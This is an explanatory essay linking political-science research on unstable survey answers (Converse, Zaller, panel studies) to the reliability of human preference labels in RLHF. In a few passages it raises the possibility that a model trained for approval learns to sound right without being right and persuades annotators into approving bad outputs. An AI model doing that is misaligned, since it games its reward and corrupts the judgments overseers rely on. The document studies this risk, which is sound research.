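# Survey answers constructed on the spot and what they predict about annotator judgments

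## Survey answers, preference labels and the question that links them

In an attitude survey, researchers ask a sample of people the same questions to estimate what a larger population thinks about taxes, immigration or a candidate for office. Since the 1960s, political scientists have gathered evidence that many of the answers do not come from opinions respondents already held. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many respondents have no stable opinion on some political issues and answer more or less at random. John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people have reasons to favor either side of an issue and base their answer on whichever reasons come to mind.

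Companies that build AI systems now collect similar answers. They show people, called annotators, two outputs of a language model (a program that generates text), ask which is better, and train the model on the replies. Each reply is a preference label. An annotator who compares two explanations of a tax rule may already hold a relevant preference, like a lifelong party supporter choosing between candidates, or may form one on the spot, like someone giving a pollster an opinion on a bill they have never heard of. How much a developer can learn from the labels, and how easily a persuasive AI system could sway the annotators, depend a good deal on which of these is closer to the truth.

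### What a survey takes for granted

The standard theory of the survey response treats a question as an instrument for reading an opinion that already exists. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025), a paper on survey method, compares this to a vending machine. The customer types a code (the question), and a mechanical arm fetches a snack (the opinion). The customer may type the wrong code (a badly written question), or the slot may be empty (a "don't know"). But any snack that drops out was there before the customer came, and the means of payment has no effect on which one it is.

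The theory therefore assumes that the opinion exists before anyone asks, and that the question measures it without changing it. Both assumptions work well enough for a person's age. With attitudes, the first assumption often fails, and people can't truthfully report an opinion they don't have.

A settled view is an opinion that a person holds before being asked and that stays much the same across time, wording and context. A constructed answer is put together on the spot, from whatever reasons are in mind. Zaller and Feldman (1992) made the best-known case for constructed answers in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They assumed that most people are in two minds about most political issues and answer from the top of their heads, and they dismissed as implausible the idea that most people have opinions as specific as the typical survey item.

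To illustrate this account, *How We Do Things with Surveys* replaces the vending machine with an arcade claw-crane game, where the player lowers a claw into a jumble of prizes and pulls one out. The analogy also shows why a constructed answer can still carry information. If nine in ten prizes are bears, the claw will mostly bring up bears, so a player can learn something about the mix of prizes from many grabs, but much less from one.

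### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and developers then usually train it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes after that. Leaving aside differences of detail, the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, give the same sequence:

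1. People compare outputs. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators record which is better. Where several annotators judge the same pair, developers combine their labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the labels to give any output a score.
3. Developers train the language model to write outputs that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

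In the last of these stages, the reward model replaces the annotators and scores outputs that no annotator has seen. A related method, direct preference optimization, trains on the labels directly, without a separate reward model, so it depends on them just as much.

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that turns comparisons into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

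P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and σ converts the gap between them into the probability that a label favours A. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability as 2 and 1. In practice the developer starts from the labels and looks for the scores that make them most probable.

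The formula doesn't show why 27 labels went to B. One possibility is that 73 annotators firmly favour A and 27 firmly favour B. Another is that only 46 firmly favour A, while the other 54 have no view and choose at random, so that about 27 of them pick each side. The expected count is 73 to 27 in both cases, and the reward model learns the same gap. A second round of labelling would distinguish the two cases, because annotators with firm views would repeat their labels, while about 27 of the 54 who chose at random would switch.

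Standard RLHF does not account for this difference. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), the usual formulation assumes that every output, given its prompt, has an underlying human-preference reward that is "fixed but unknown to the learner". A label is then a noisy reading of a reward that already exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, break the assumption into three parts: each person has a preference about the output, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. They doubt the first two for value-laden tasks, but grant that many labels on clear differences of quality probably satisfy them.

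The parallel with surveys is imperfect because a pollster wants the respondent's own opinion, whereas some developers want annotators to apply a house standard. Coyne calls this role "extension", in which annotators answer as they think the designers would, and the designers are free to overrule them. An annotator in this role needs no prior preference, but does need a stable interpretation of the instructions before the question is asked. Words like "helpful" do not guarantee one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Coyne also describes annotators as sources of evidence, about facts or about what a community thinks, and as a representative body with some authority to decide how a system should behave. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, developers must again assume,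 as pollsters do, that people hold opinions before they are asked.

Developers also tend to ask for preferences where settled views seem least likely. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and illustrates this with two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Few people already have a view on such poems, but annotators may still have to choose. An early Anthropic scale had eight points and no midpoint, so annotators had to lean towards one answer. According to Lambert, nearly all developers then reduce such graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which treats a slight leaning the same as a strong conviction.

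### Where human labels are still in use

Human labels are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies as a judge (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that a program can verify, while preference-based reward models apply broadly but need labels and can be opaque.

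Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes in unusual detail how the developers combined human judgments with automated ones. They trained one specialist model for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. For the helpfulness and safety model, they used a reward model trained only on the judgments of human annotators from several vendors. AI judges covered behaviour that the developers wanted to adjust quickly, and programs checked instructions such as a word limit. The AI judges' rubrics tended to make answers longer and more heavily styled, which the human-trained reward model helped to limit. But in one audit, that reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the safety policy, so the developers let a separate safety judge reject such responses whatever their other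 scores.

People also judge finished models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks in which professional raters preferred the company's model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Some developers collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, for example, takes the rewards for its RLHF stage from an existing open reward model. It is hard to say how common each arrangement is. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF, with little transparency about the process.

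### The argument from weak campaigns

Preference labels are useful for training only while the outputs people approve of are better, on the whole, than the outputs they reject. This has to remain true after a model has been trained extensively to win approval. If a model learned to sound right without being right, approval would no longer indicate a better output.

Political science seems to offer some reassurance. Election campaigns barely change voters' minds, so people must be hard to persuade. If so, a model cannot easily talk annotators into approving bad outputs, and their approval should stay informative.

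Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay on AI and elections, defends the part about voters. It argues against alarm partly on the grounds that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. The essay cites Kalla and Broockman, whose best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections is zero. It also cites a study in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. Commercial advertising is little more effective, as a 1% rise in spending typically raises sales by about 0.1%. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) has since cast doubt on the general claim that people are hard to persuade, reporting experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans.

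Simon and Altay write about elections and do not extend their argument to annotators. A defender of preference labelling might well do so, but would have to assume that annotators share the traits that make voters hard to persuade. Simon and Altay stress that voters come to an election with predispositions, meaning stable values, interests and party loyalties that lead them to accept some messages and reject others. An estimate of zero for campaign effects therefore describes how people with those predispositions respond, not how people respond in general. The essay also includes examples of people changing their minds at once. People who heard that Queen Elizabeth II had died believed it immediately because they trusted the source and had no reason to resist.

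An annotator cannot have a prior view of an output that was only just generated. Annotation also removes one of the obstacles the essay lists for campaigns, the difficulty of reaching an audience, because companies pay annotators to read, while most adverts have to compete for people's attention.

One decent reply is that people can judge a new object by a standard they already hold. A voter who has never heard of a candidate can still go by the party label, and an annotator may bring to every new output a firm dislike of false statements, padding or rudeness. If those standards decide most labels, the labels could be as firm as votes. Another decent reply is that people may have a general wariness that does not depend on prior views. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news and erred on the side of disbelief.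 It is less clear how far this wariness protects annotators who judge material outside their own knowledge and have little to check it against.

The campaign evidence applies to preference labels only to the extent that the labels behave like settled views. If annotators instead construct their answers on the spot, their approval might still be informative for some other reason, but small campaign effects would not be evidence that it is.

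### Telling a settled view from a constructed answer

Researchers can't directly observe whether an annotator already held a view, but answers that report an existing view should behave differently from answers constructed on the spot. *Attitudes as Global and Local Action Guides* contrasts a more malleable picture of attitudes with an older view, on which attitudes stay consistent across time and contexts until someone openly tries to change them. Ghafouri and colleagues list stability over time, robustness to equivalent wordings, coherence with related attitudes and the ability to predict actual choices as marks of a genuine preference. The last is hard to use because annotators seldom face a real choice that matches the label. This report uses resistance to persuasion instead, because the argument from campaigns depends on it.

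| What to observe | If the label expresses a settled view | If the label is a constructed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | The same annotator gives the same label to the same pair weeks later | The label often changes although the pair has not |
| Robustness to wording | Equivalent questions, formats and orders produce the same label | Small changes in the question shift the label |
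| Constraint | One label predicts the same annotator's labels on related pairs | Labels on related pairs hang together loosely |
| Resistance to persuasion | One-sided arguments and a confident tone move few labels | They move many |

Survey researchers use the term "constraint" for how well a person's answer on one issue predicts their answers on others. For example, a voter's position on taxes may predict their position on public spending.

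None of these tests is conclusive on its own. An annotator who guesses between two options both times will agree with themselves half the time, so 70% agreement is only 20 points above chance. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will look perfectly stable and show constraint without having any view of the content. To detect that habit, an experimenter has to vary length while holding quality fixed.

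Persuasion needs the most care because developers should want annotators to change their judgments in some cases. An annotator who learns that the preferred output contains a factual error should switch, however settled the original view was. A change counts against a label only when the annotator is responding to something irrelevant to quality, such as a more confident tone in the same mistaken answer.

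## Panel studies: do people give the same answer twice?

Researchers can test whether an answer reports a settled view by asking again later. A panel study asks the same people the same questions on two or more occasions, so researchers can follow individuals as well as totals. Totals alone can mislead. Support for a policy might be 60% in one year and 60% two years later because nobody changed their answer, or because a fifth of the sample switched each way.

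The argument began with a panel study by the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan, which interviewed the same national sample of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and asked about policy issues ranging from school desegregation to foreign aid. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, found little constraint among ordinary Americans, meaning that a person's position on one issue was a poor guide to their position on another. But ordinary people could have well-organised beliefs that each person organises differently, so that the patterns disappear in averages. Converse used eight of the panel questions to test this explanation. If it were right, each person's answers should at least stay the same from one interview to the next.

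People often changed sides between interviews. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their positions over two years. Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute, that Converse had no panel of American politicians to check this against.

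Party identification, meaning whether people think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans, was far more stable than answers to any of the policy questions. Researchers usually measure stability by the correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else and 0 means that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Smith puts the correlations for the policy questions at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 over two years. The most stable policy answers concerned school desegregation, fair treatment for Black Americans and guaranteed jobs. Answers about foreign aid were less stable, and those about the government's role in electric power and housing were the least stable. Converse thought the gap between party and policy ironic, since in theory parties exist to bring about policies, and people ought to hold firmer views on policies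 than on parties.

### The black-and-white model

Two findings counted against the idea that answers were unstable because people had changed their minds. First, the national totals barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel changes in the other almost exactly, on issue after issue. Second, answers from 1956 predicted those of 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. If opinions had been drifting steadily, the older answers would have been worse predictors. For example, a correlation of 0.6 between interviews two years apart would fall to about 0.36 over four years.

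Converse argued that only two simple mixtures of people could produce this. In one, some respondents deliberately switch sides at every interview, remembering each time which side they took two years earlier. He dismissed this as nonsensical. He called the other the "black and white" model, in which some people hold a view that never changes and everybody else answers at random. Political scientists call these random answers, given by people with no opinion on the matter, nonattitudes.

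In the model for a question with two possible answers, s is the share of people with a fixed view.

1. People with a fixed view always repeat their answer. They contribute s to the share who agree with themselves.
2. The remaining 1 − s toss a coin each time. Two tosses match half the time, so this group contributes (1 − s)/2.
3. Total agreement is therefore s + (1 − s)/2, which simplifies to (1 + s)/2.

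Setting this equal to 0.65, the 13 in 20 from the panel, gives s = 0.30. So out of every 20 people, 6 have an opinion and 14 don't, and 7 of those 14 repeat their answer by luck. A 65% agreement rate is therefore compatible with 70% of respondents having no view, even though that rate sounds tolerable.

The model also explains why answers correlate as strongly after four years as after two. People with fixed views give the same answer every time, and everyone else answers as if by a new coin toss at each interview. If the two sides are equally popular, the correlation between answers in any two interviews is s.

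A third interview allowed a stricter test. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must be answering at random, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should be uncorrelated. With s = 0.30, 65 of every 100 respondents would not switch: 30 with a fixed view and 35 who gave the same answer twice by chance. Among these 65, the correlation between 1958 and 1960 should be 30/65, or 0.46, well above the correlation for all respondents.

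Converse tried this first on the least stable question, which asked whether private business, and not the government, should "handle" such things as electric power and housing. He expected it to suit the model because it is both ideological and remote. People who understood the stakes would be hard to move, most others would never have thought about it, and little had happened between 1956 and 1960 to change anyone's mind. From an overall correlation of 0.24 he predicted a fork into 0.00 and 0.47. The data gave 0.004 and 0.49. (The even-split arithmetic above would turn 0.24 into 0.39 and not 0.47. His note on the test explains its logic but does not show the calculation.)

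The other questions fitted the model less well. One pair of correlations was 0.07 and 0.35. Real conversion would produce a correlation above zero among switchers, because someone who turned against foreign aid in 1958 for a reason would tend to still oppose it in 1960. Converse concluded that these questions also had a small "third force" of people who had changed their minds, which is plausible given that the period included the school desegregation crisis at Little Rock and exposés of waste in foreign aid. He conceded that the pure model would probably fail a significance test on these questions. The claim that nearly all the change was random therefore rests mainly on one question out of eight.

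The estimate of 30% also depends on the coin being fair. Smith recounts that critics found the spread of answers inconsistent with a fair coin, and that Converse replied that the coin could be biased. That reply seems reasonable, but it changes the estimate. If people without a view say "agree" 70% of the time, two of their answers will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If 65% of all respondents give the same answer twice, then only about one in six has a fixed view.

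The interviewers told respondents that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion on every issue, and many respondents declined to give one. The people who gave random answers could have declined too, so pressure from the interviewers is an unlikely explanation for those answers.

### Issue publics

Converse found that different controversies led different people to form real opinions, so the same 30% of Americans did not hold all the real opinions. He called the people with a real opinion on an issue its "issue public". For example, one person might follow race policy and be indifferent to foreign aid, while a neighbour does the reverse.

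He estimated the size of each public by leaving out everyone who switched sides or ever said they had no opinion. No public included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for power and housing included less than 20%. Most people belonged to some publics and not others, though the number who belonged to all eight and the number who belonged to none were each more than five times what chance would produce.

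If this is right, the same question should work well for some people and badly for others. To check, Converse searched the open-ended parts of the interviews for people who had raised a particular controversy without prompting. These groups were small, but their answers to the standard question on that controversy were much more stable than average, and nearly as stable as party identification.

The same reasoning would apply to annotators. An experienced programmer might have firm views about code and none about poems, so a single agreement rate for all their labels would not accurately describe their labels for either code or poems.

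### The reply: stable opinions and bad questions

The main alternative, which survey researchers call measurement error, attributes the randomness to the question. On this view, everyone has a fairly definite opinion, but the question is vague and the answer categories don't quite fit. People therefore interpret the question a little differently each time, and their answers vary even though their opinions stay the same.

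Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, built a statistical model of such vagueness, applied it to Converse's panel and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to the questions. How the same data could support such a different conclusion is easiest to see in a common three-interview version of this approach. Say that each observed correlation is the product of two things: the reliability of the question, R, and the true stability of the opinion over the period. Let a be true stability from 1956 to 1958, and b true stability from 1958 to 1960. Then:

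- correlation of 1956 with 1958 = R × a
- correlation of 1958 with 1960 = R × b
- correlation of 1956 with 1960 = R × a × b

Dividing the third line by the second gives a. If all three correlations are 0.3, then a = 0.3/0.3 = 1, b is also 1, and R is 0.3. Under this model, the underlying opinions are perfectly stable and the question measures them very unreliably. Converse inferred random answers from the same flat pattern. Smith reports that estimates of true stability from such models usually exceed 0.90.

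The model's estimates sometimes exceed 1, though the true values cannot. This happens whenever the four-year correlation is higher than a two-year one. Smith counts 6 such cases among 36 estimates in a reanalysis of the panel by Robert Erikson (1979), and 16 among 32 in another set of data. Estimates above 1 show that the model's assumptions don't hold exactly, and estimates below 1 may be just as distorted without any visible sign of it. A more basic problem is that the model treats all random variation as measurement error, so a person who answers by tossing a coin adds to the "error" in the same way as a badly worded question.

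Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, objected more to the concept than to the statistics. They rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans have true attitudes and that the rest either decline to answer or answer randomly. In their view, a person's responses vary around an attitude because of mood, circumstances and the difficulty of expressing an exact feeling on a crude scale. They were surely right that variation alone doesn't show that the attitude is missing. According to Smith, Converse replied that he had counted only people who switched sides on an issue, and that ordinary variation around a real opinion should seldom be large enough to make someone switch.

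Erikson proposed a more direct test. If switchers have no opinion, their answers should be unrelated to their answers on other issues. Using gamma, another measure of association, he found an average of 0.60 among people who kept the same side and 0.29 among people who switched. Since 0.29 isn't zero, he rejected the literal black-and-white model. Smith thought the drop from 0.60 to 0.29 was just as impressive as the association that remained, and pointed out that Converse had claimed pure randomness only for the question on power and housing. When Smith related that question to the other domestic ones, the average gamma among people who kept their side was 0.45 in 1956 and 0.41 in 1958. Among switchers it was only 0.09 and 0.13, so they had slight leanings at most.

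Achen and Erikson also found that educated and politically interested people gave no more stable answers than anyone else, and Smith found essentially the same in the panel. This counts against the nonattitude account, since people who follow politics should have more real opinions. The idea of issue publics partly answers this objection, because general interest in politics is a poor guide to whether someone cares about foreign aid in particular. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose telephone panels Smith cites, found that people who considered an issue important gave more consistent answers about it, while education only sometimes predicted consistency.

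Converse had anticipated the objection that bad questions caused the unstable answers. He asked what it could mean to call an instrument perfectly reliable for one class of people and totally unreliable for another. If people who care about race policy answer the race question consistently and others don't, the wording can't fully explain the difference, because everyone heard the same words. He added that the questions put the issues much as politicians did, so people who could not answer them meaningfully probably also had trouble following the political debate.

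This is a good argument, but it relies most on the worst-written question. The question asks about electric power and housing together, and the word "handle" is vague. Smith imagines someone who favours private power companies under strict regulation, and private housing with some public housing for the poor, which was a common, mildly liberal position in the 1950s. Without changing their opinion, this person could strongly agree with the statement one day because they were thinking of private ownership, and strongly disagree the next because they were thinking of the safeguards it leaves out.

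A later panel allows a cleaner comparison. In 1972, 1974 and 1976, it asked people to rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer" from cold to warm, using questions that were identical except for the name. Ratings of Edward Kennedy, whom nearly everyone knew, correlated at 0.72 over two years and 0.67 over four. Ratings of Henry Jackson, a less famous senator, correlated at 0.45 and 0.34. An unreliable rating scale would have affected both men's ratings equally, so it can't explain the difference. Smith accepts Converse's explanation that more people had no real opinion of Jackson, although the drop from 0.45 to 0.34 suggests that some people were also changing their minds.

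### Averaging several questions

The standard remedy for noisy questions is to ask several on the same subject and average the answers, because a misreading that pushes one answer to the left is often offset by another that pushes an answer to the right. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) applied this to political opinions in *The Strength of Issues* and found that stability rose with the number of questions. They argued that most people have stable opinions, at least about broad areas such as economic policy. In their data, the correlation between interviews differed by only about 0.15 between the most and the least politically knowledgeable people, which also suggests that the noise came from the questions.

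Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, reproduced both results but disputed what they mean. In a panel that ran from 1972 to 1976, they combined four economic questions: taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. The average correlation between the first and last interviews rose from 0.43 with one question to 0.61 with all four. General political knowledge made little difference. When respondents were divided into fifths by knowledge, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.67.

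Freeder and colleagues then sorted people by a narrower measure. They counted how often each person put the Democratic presidential candidate to the left of the Republican on the same four issues in both interviews.

| Issues on which the respondent placed the candidates correctly | Correlation between 1972 and 1976, four questions averaged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| One | 0.55 |
| Two | 0.54 |
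| Three | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.88 |

Everyone in the table answered the same questions, and their answers were averaged in the same way. If vague questions caused most of the instability, averaging should have made the answers of people in the top row stable too. It is hard to see why the same questions would be so much vaguer to people who don't know where the candidates stand, unless that lack of knowledge is part of the problem. Freeder and colleagues also point out that averaging reduces random noise from any source. A person whose opinions really fluctuate will look steadier on an average of four answers than on one, so the rise from 0.43 to 0.61 doesn't show where the noise came from.

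Similar patterns appeared in other American and British panels. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, close to Converse's figures. They also find that knowing the parties' positions goes with stable views mainly among people who agree with their own party. They leave open which causes which. Some people may learn where the parties stand because they care about an issue, while others may learn where their party stands and adopt its position. People in the second group answer consistently because their party loyalty is stable, and they may have no independent view on an issue such as health insurance.

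### How much of the variation is noise?

The dispute so far has been about whether people have real opinions, yes or no. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, asked how much of the variation in answers comes from each of three sources. They treat an answer as a sum:

answer = ideology + personal view of this issue + fluctuation on this occasion

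The ideological part of an answer is what one could predict from the person's answers on other issues. The personal part is stable across interviews but unrelated to other issues. The rest changes between interviews. Separating the three parts requires questions on many issues and at least two interviews with each person. Lauderdale and colleagues used a January 2014 survey of 1,137 people, 513 of whom answered again in late February. The answer options described specific policies, with the status quo in the middle, which reduces the risk that people merely used the scale differently each time.

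On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, personal views for 42% and instability for 45%. Instability was lower among politically knowledgeable people (38%) than among others (51%), but still considerable. It was highest for questions about unions and lower for immigration, marijuana and gay rights. Because these are shares of variation, not of people, an instability of 45% could come from nearly half the respondents answering at random or from everyone wavering somewhat.

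The large personal share counts against part of Converse's argument. He thought ordinary people's answers were too unstable to reflect real but individual combinations of opinions. Here, stable views that don't follow a single left-right dimension account for three times as much variation as ideology does. Adding a second ideological dimension raises ideology's share to 24%, which is still less than the share for personal views. So in surveys, low constraint is weak evidence that people lack opinions, and the same caution seems sensible for preference labels. An annotator whose labels on related pairs are only loosely consistent with each other may have firm but unusual tastes.

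People were also more consistent about which way they wanted policy to move than about how far. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the answer options into three (move left, keep the status quo, move right), the ideological share rose to 20% and the share due to instability fell by the same amount.

With only two interviews, the calculation can't separate fluctuation from real changes of opinion, though much real change in six or seven weeks would be surprising. Zaller and Feldman cite work on panels with three and five interviews that suggests almost all instability is random.

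### Asking twice in one sitting

In the newest study, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same question twice within a single survey, usually a few minutes apart at most. In the standard version, respondents choose between two invented candidates, described in a table by features such as age and experience. After a few similar tables with other candidates, they see the first table again. Hardly anyone can have found a reason to change their mind in that time, and people don't seem to notice the repetition. In an earlier study with the same design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

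Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer. Jenke and King compared this with a 1948 panel in Elmira, New York, that asked people about their vote twice, a month apart. After allowing for people who dropped out, they estimated that between 11% and 33% changed their answer, with a midpoint of 22%. Decades of improvements to questionnaires had apparently not reduced the rate.

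They tested this more directly by comparing four older questions from the American National Election Studies with improved versions, and found no significant change in instability for any of them. Their explanation is that better wording mostly removes bias. If a loaded word pushes both of a person's answers in the same direction, removing it shifts both answers and leaves the difference between them unchanged. This result weakens the claim that flawed questions cause most of the instability, but doesn't refute it. Instability in their surveys ranged from almost nothing for a question about gender to 53% for a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. Some of that range must reflect the subject, and seven options give people more ways to change their answers than two do, but some of it may well reflect how hard the question is to understand.

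People answered less consistently when they had very little time. When Jenke and King randomly assigned time limits, people with two seconds per choice changed their answers about half the time, as they would if choosing at random. People with six seconds changed their answers 26% of the time. In their observational data, instability fell as people took longer, up to about ten seconds, and then stayed at 22%.

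Jenke and King attribute much of the remaining inconsistency to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that a person can have a real preference and still act on it only some of the time. If someone picks their preferred option with probability p on each occasion, the chance of two different answers is 2p(1 − p). A change rate of 23% corresponds to p = 0.87 if p is the same for everyone. To show that people do choose this way, Jenke and King told respondents that one candidate had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four offices using that information. Anyone who wanted the best odds would pick that candidate every time, but 45% did not. Across eight experiments of this kind, about half of the respondents mixed their choices.

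That shows that many people randomise when a researcher gives them the odds, but we can only infer that they do the same when asked about abortion or taxes. Jenke and King also argue that people must have real preferences on major issues because attempts to persuade them usually fail, which is the argument from weak campaigns used for a different purpose. This argument doesn't apply to most of Jenke and King's questions, because respondents can't already have an opinion about a candidate the researchers have just assembled from a list of features. They have to judge something new by whatever general standards they have, which is very close to what annotators do when they compare two new outputs. If the comparison holds, a change rate of around a quarter would be ordinary for attentive annotators and not a sign of carelessness.

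### What repeated answers cannot decide

Three interviews are too few to separate people with no opinion from people with a wavering one. Two imaginary populations of 100 people illustrate this. Both answer a two-choice question on which the two sides are equally popular. In the first population, 30 people have a fixed view and 70 toss a coin, as in the black-and-white model. In the second, all 100 have a real leaning and pick the side they lean towards 77% of the time.

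| | 30 fixed, 70 tossing a coin | All 100 leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Same answer in all three interviews | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Correlation between any two interviews | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Among people who switched, second answer predicts third | No | No |
| Same answer in all four interviews | 38.8% | 36.1% |

The first four rows are the same for both populations, including the fork that seemed to confirm the black-and-white model. The fork appears in both because a person whose leaning stays constant is as likely to answer "A then B" as "B then A", so the order of the two answers doesn't help predict the next one. The near-perfect fit of the power-and-housing question is good evidence that little real change was taking place, but not that most people had no opinion.

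Converse saw a version of this problem and conceded in a note that people who understood the question but felt exactly torn would also answer at random. He thought it absurd that one question could leave some people certain and everyone else in perfect conflict. He also said that the data could be explained without people in between, who would choose one side 60% or 80% of the time. He was right, but three interviews can't rule such people out, and their existence is quite plausible if, as Zaller and Feldman hold, people answer from a mixed stock of reasons. A fourth interview begins to separate the two populations, though by less than three percentage points in this example. According to Freeder and colleagues, studies that fitted such mixtures to four-interview panels got results closer to Converse's and Zaller's accounts than to the measurement-error account.

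Stable answers can also mislead. Smith describes respondents who tend to agree with any statement they don't understand, or who pick the middle option because it seems safe. They may give the same answer every time, and a panel study would count them as having a fixed view.

For preference labels, the difference between the two populations matters most when someone is trying to influence the annotators. In one population, 70 of every 100 people are coin tossers, who have no view with which to resist a confident but wrong answer, while in the other everyone has at least a leaning. Both would produce 65% agreement if a developer sent the same pairs out twice, so to tell them apart the developer would have to change something between rounds, such as the wording of the question or the arguments the annotators see.

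## Zaller's receive-accept-sample model and what it predicts for annotators

In a panel study, a respondent who has a real leaning but picks the other side a quarter of the time is hard to distinguish from one who answers at random. Zaller and Feldman proposed an explanation for such partly stable leanings, based on the idea of a consideration, which is any reason for favouring one side of an issue over the other. For example, someone answering a question about defence spending might think of waste at the Pentagon, and that consideration may well decide the answer.

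The account has three axioms:

- Ambivalence: most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
- Response: people answer a survey question by averaging across the considerations that are salient to them at that moment.
- Accessibility: chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, and those a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to.

Someone who has thought a lot about an issue may average over several considerations when answering, while someone hurrying through a long questionnaire may think of only one. Zaller and Feldman imagine a person 80% of whose considerations favour the liberal side. If she answers from a single consideration each time, she will give the liberal answer 80% of the time, which is enough to produce about as much switching as Converse found.

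In the older dispute, Zaller and Feldman therefore agree with Converse that vague questions are not the whole problem, and with Achen that most people who change their answers are not simply guessing.

### How messages become considerations

The three axioms don't explain how considerations get into people's heads. Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) adds that part, and the result is the receive-accept-sample model. In *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, the chapter that introduces the model, he concedes that it only approximates how people process information. The book has four axioms, which Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces in full. In paraphrase:

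1. Reception: the more a person engages mentally with an issue, the more likely they are to come across messages about it and understand them.
2. Resistance: people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions, but only to the extent that they know enough to see the conflict.
3. Accessibility: the more recently a person has thought about a consideration, the less time they need to retrieve it, or others related to it.
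4. Response: people answer by averaging across the considerations that are immediately accessible to them.

Ambivalence is no longer an axiom because it follows from the other axioms. People who don't notice that an argument clashes with their values will accept it, so over the years they will pick up arguments from both sides.

The resistance axiom matters most for annotators. A conservative who hears a technical argument for a new banking rule can discount it if she knows that her party opposes the rule. If she doesn't know this, even strong conservatism won't help her resist the argument. Zaller called the information that connects the rule to her politics a cueing message.

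Reception and resistance pull in opposite directions. People who follow politics closely hear more messages but are also better equipped to reject them. The model therefore multiplies two probabilities:

chance of change = chance of reception × chance of acceptance, given reception

*Opinion polarization in the Receipt-Accept-Sample model* (Kułakowski, 2008) gives the equations. Reception rises with political awareness along an S-shaped curve. Acceptance also follows an S-shaped curve, σ(b₀ + b₁W + b₂P), where σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model, W is awareness, P is the person's predisposition to accept the message, and b₀ reflects the message's difficulty or credibility. Acceptance falls with awareness only if b₁ is negative. The formula is cruder than the axiom because it makes aware people more resistant to every message, not only to those that conflict with their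 values.

The invented numbers below illustrate the effect of the multiplication when a message conflicts with people's predispositions. "Quiet" means the message gets little coverage, and "loud" means it is hard to miss.

| Political awareness | Acceptance, if received | Reception of a quiet message | Chance of change | Reception of a loud message | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
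| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

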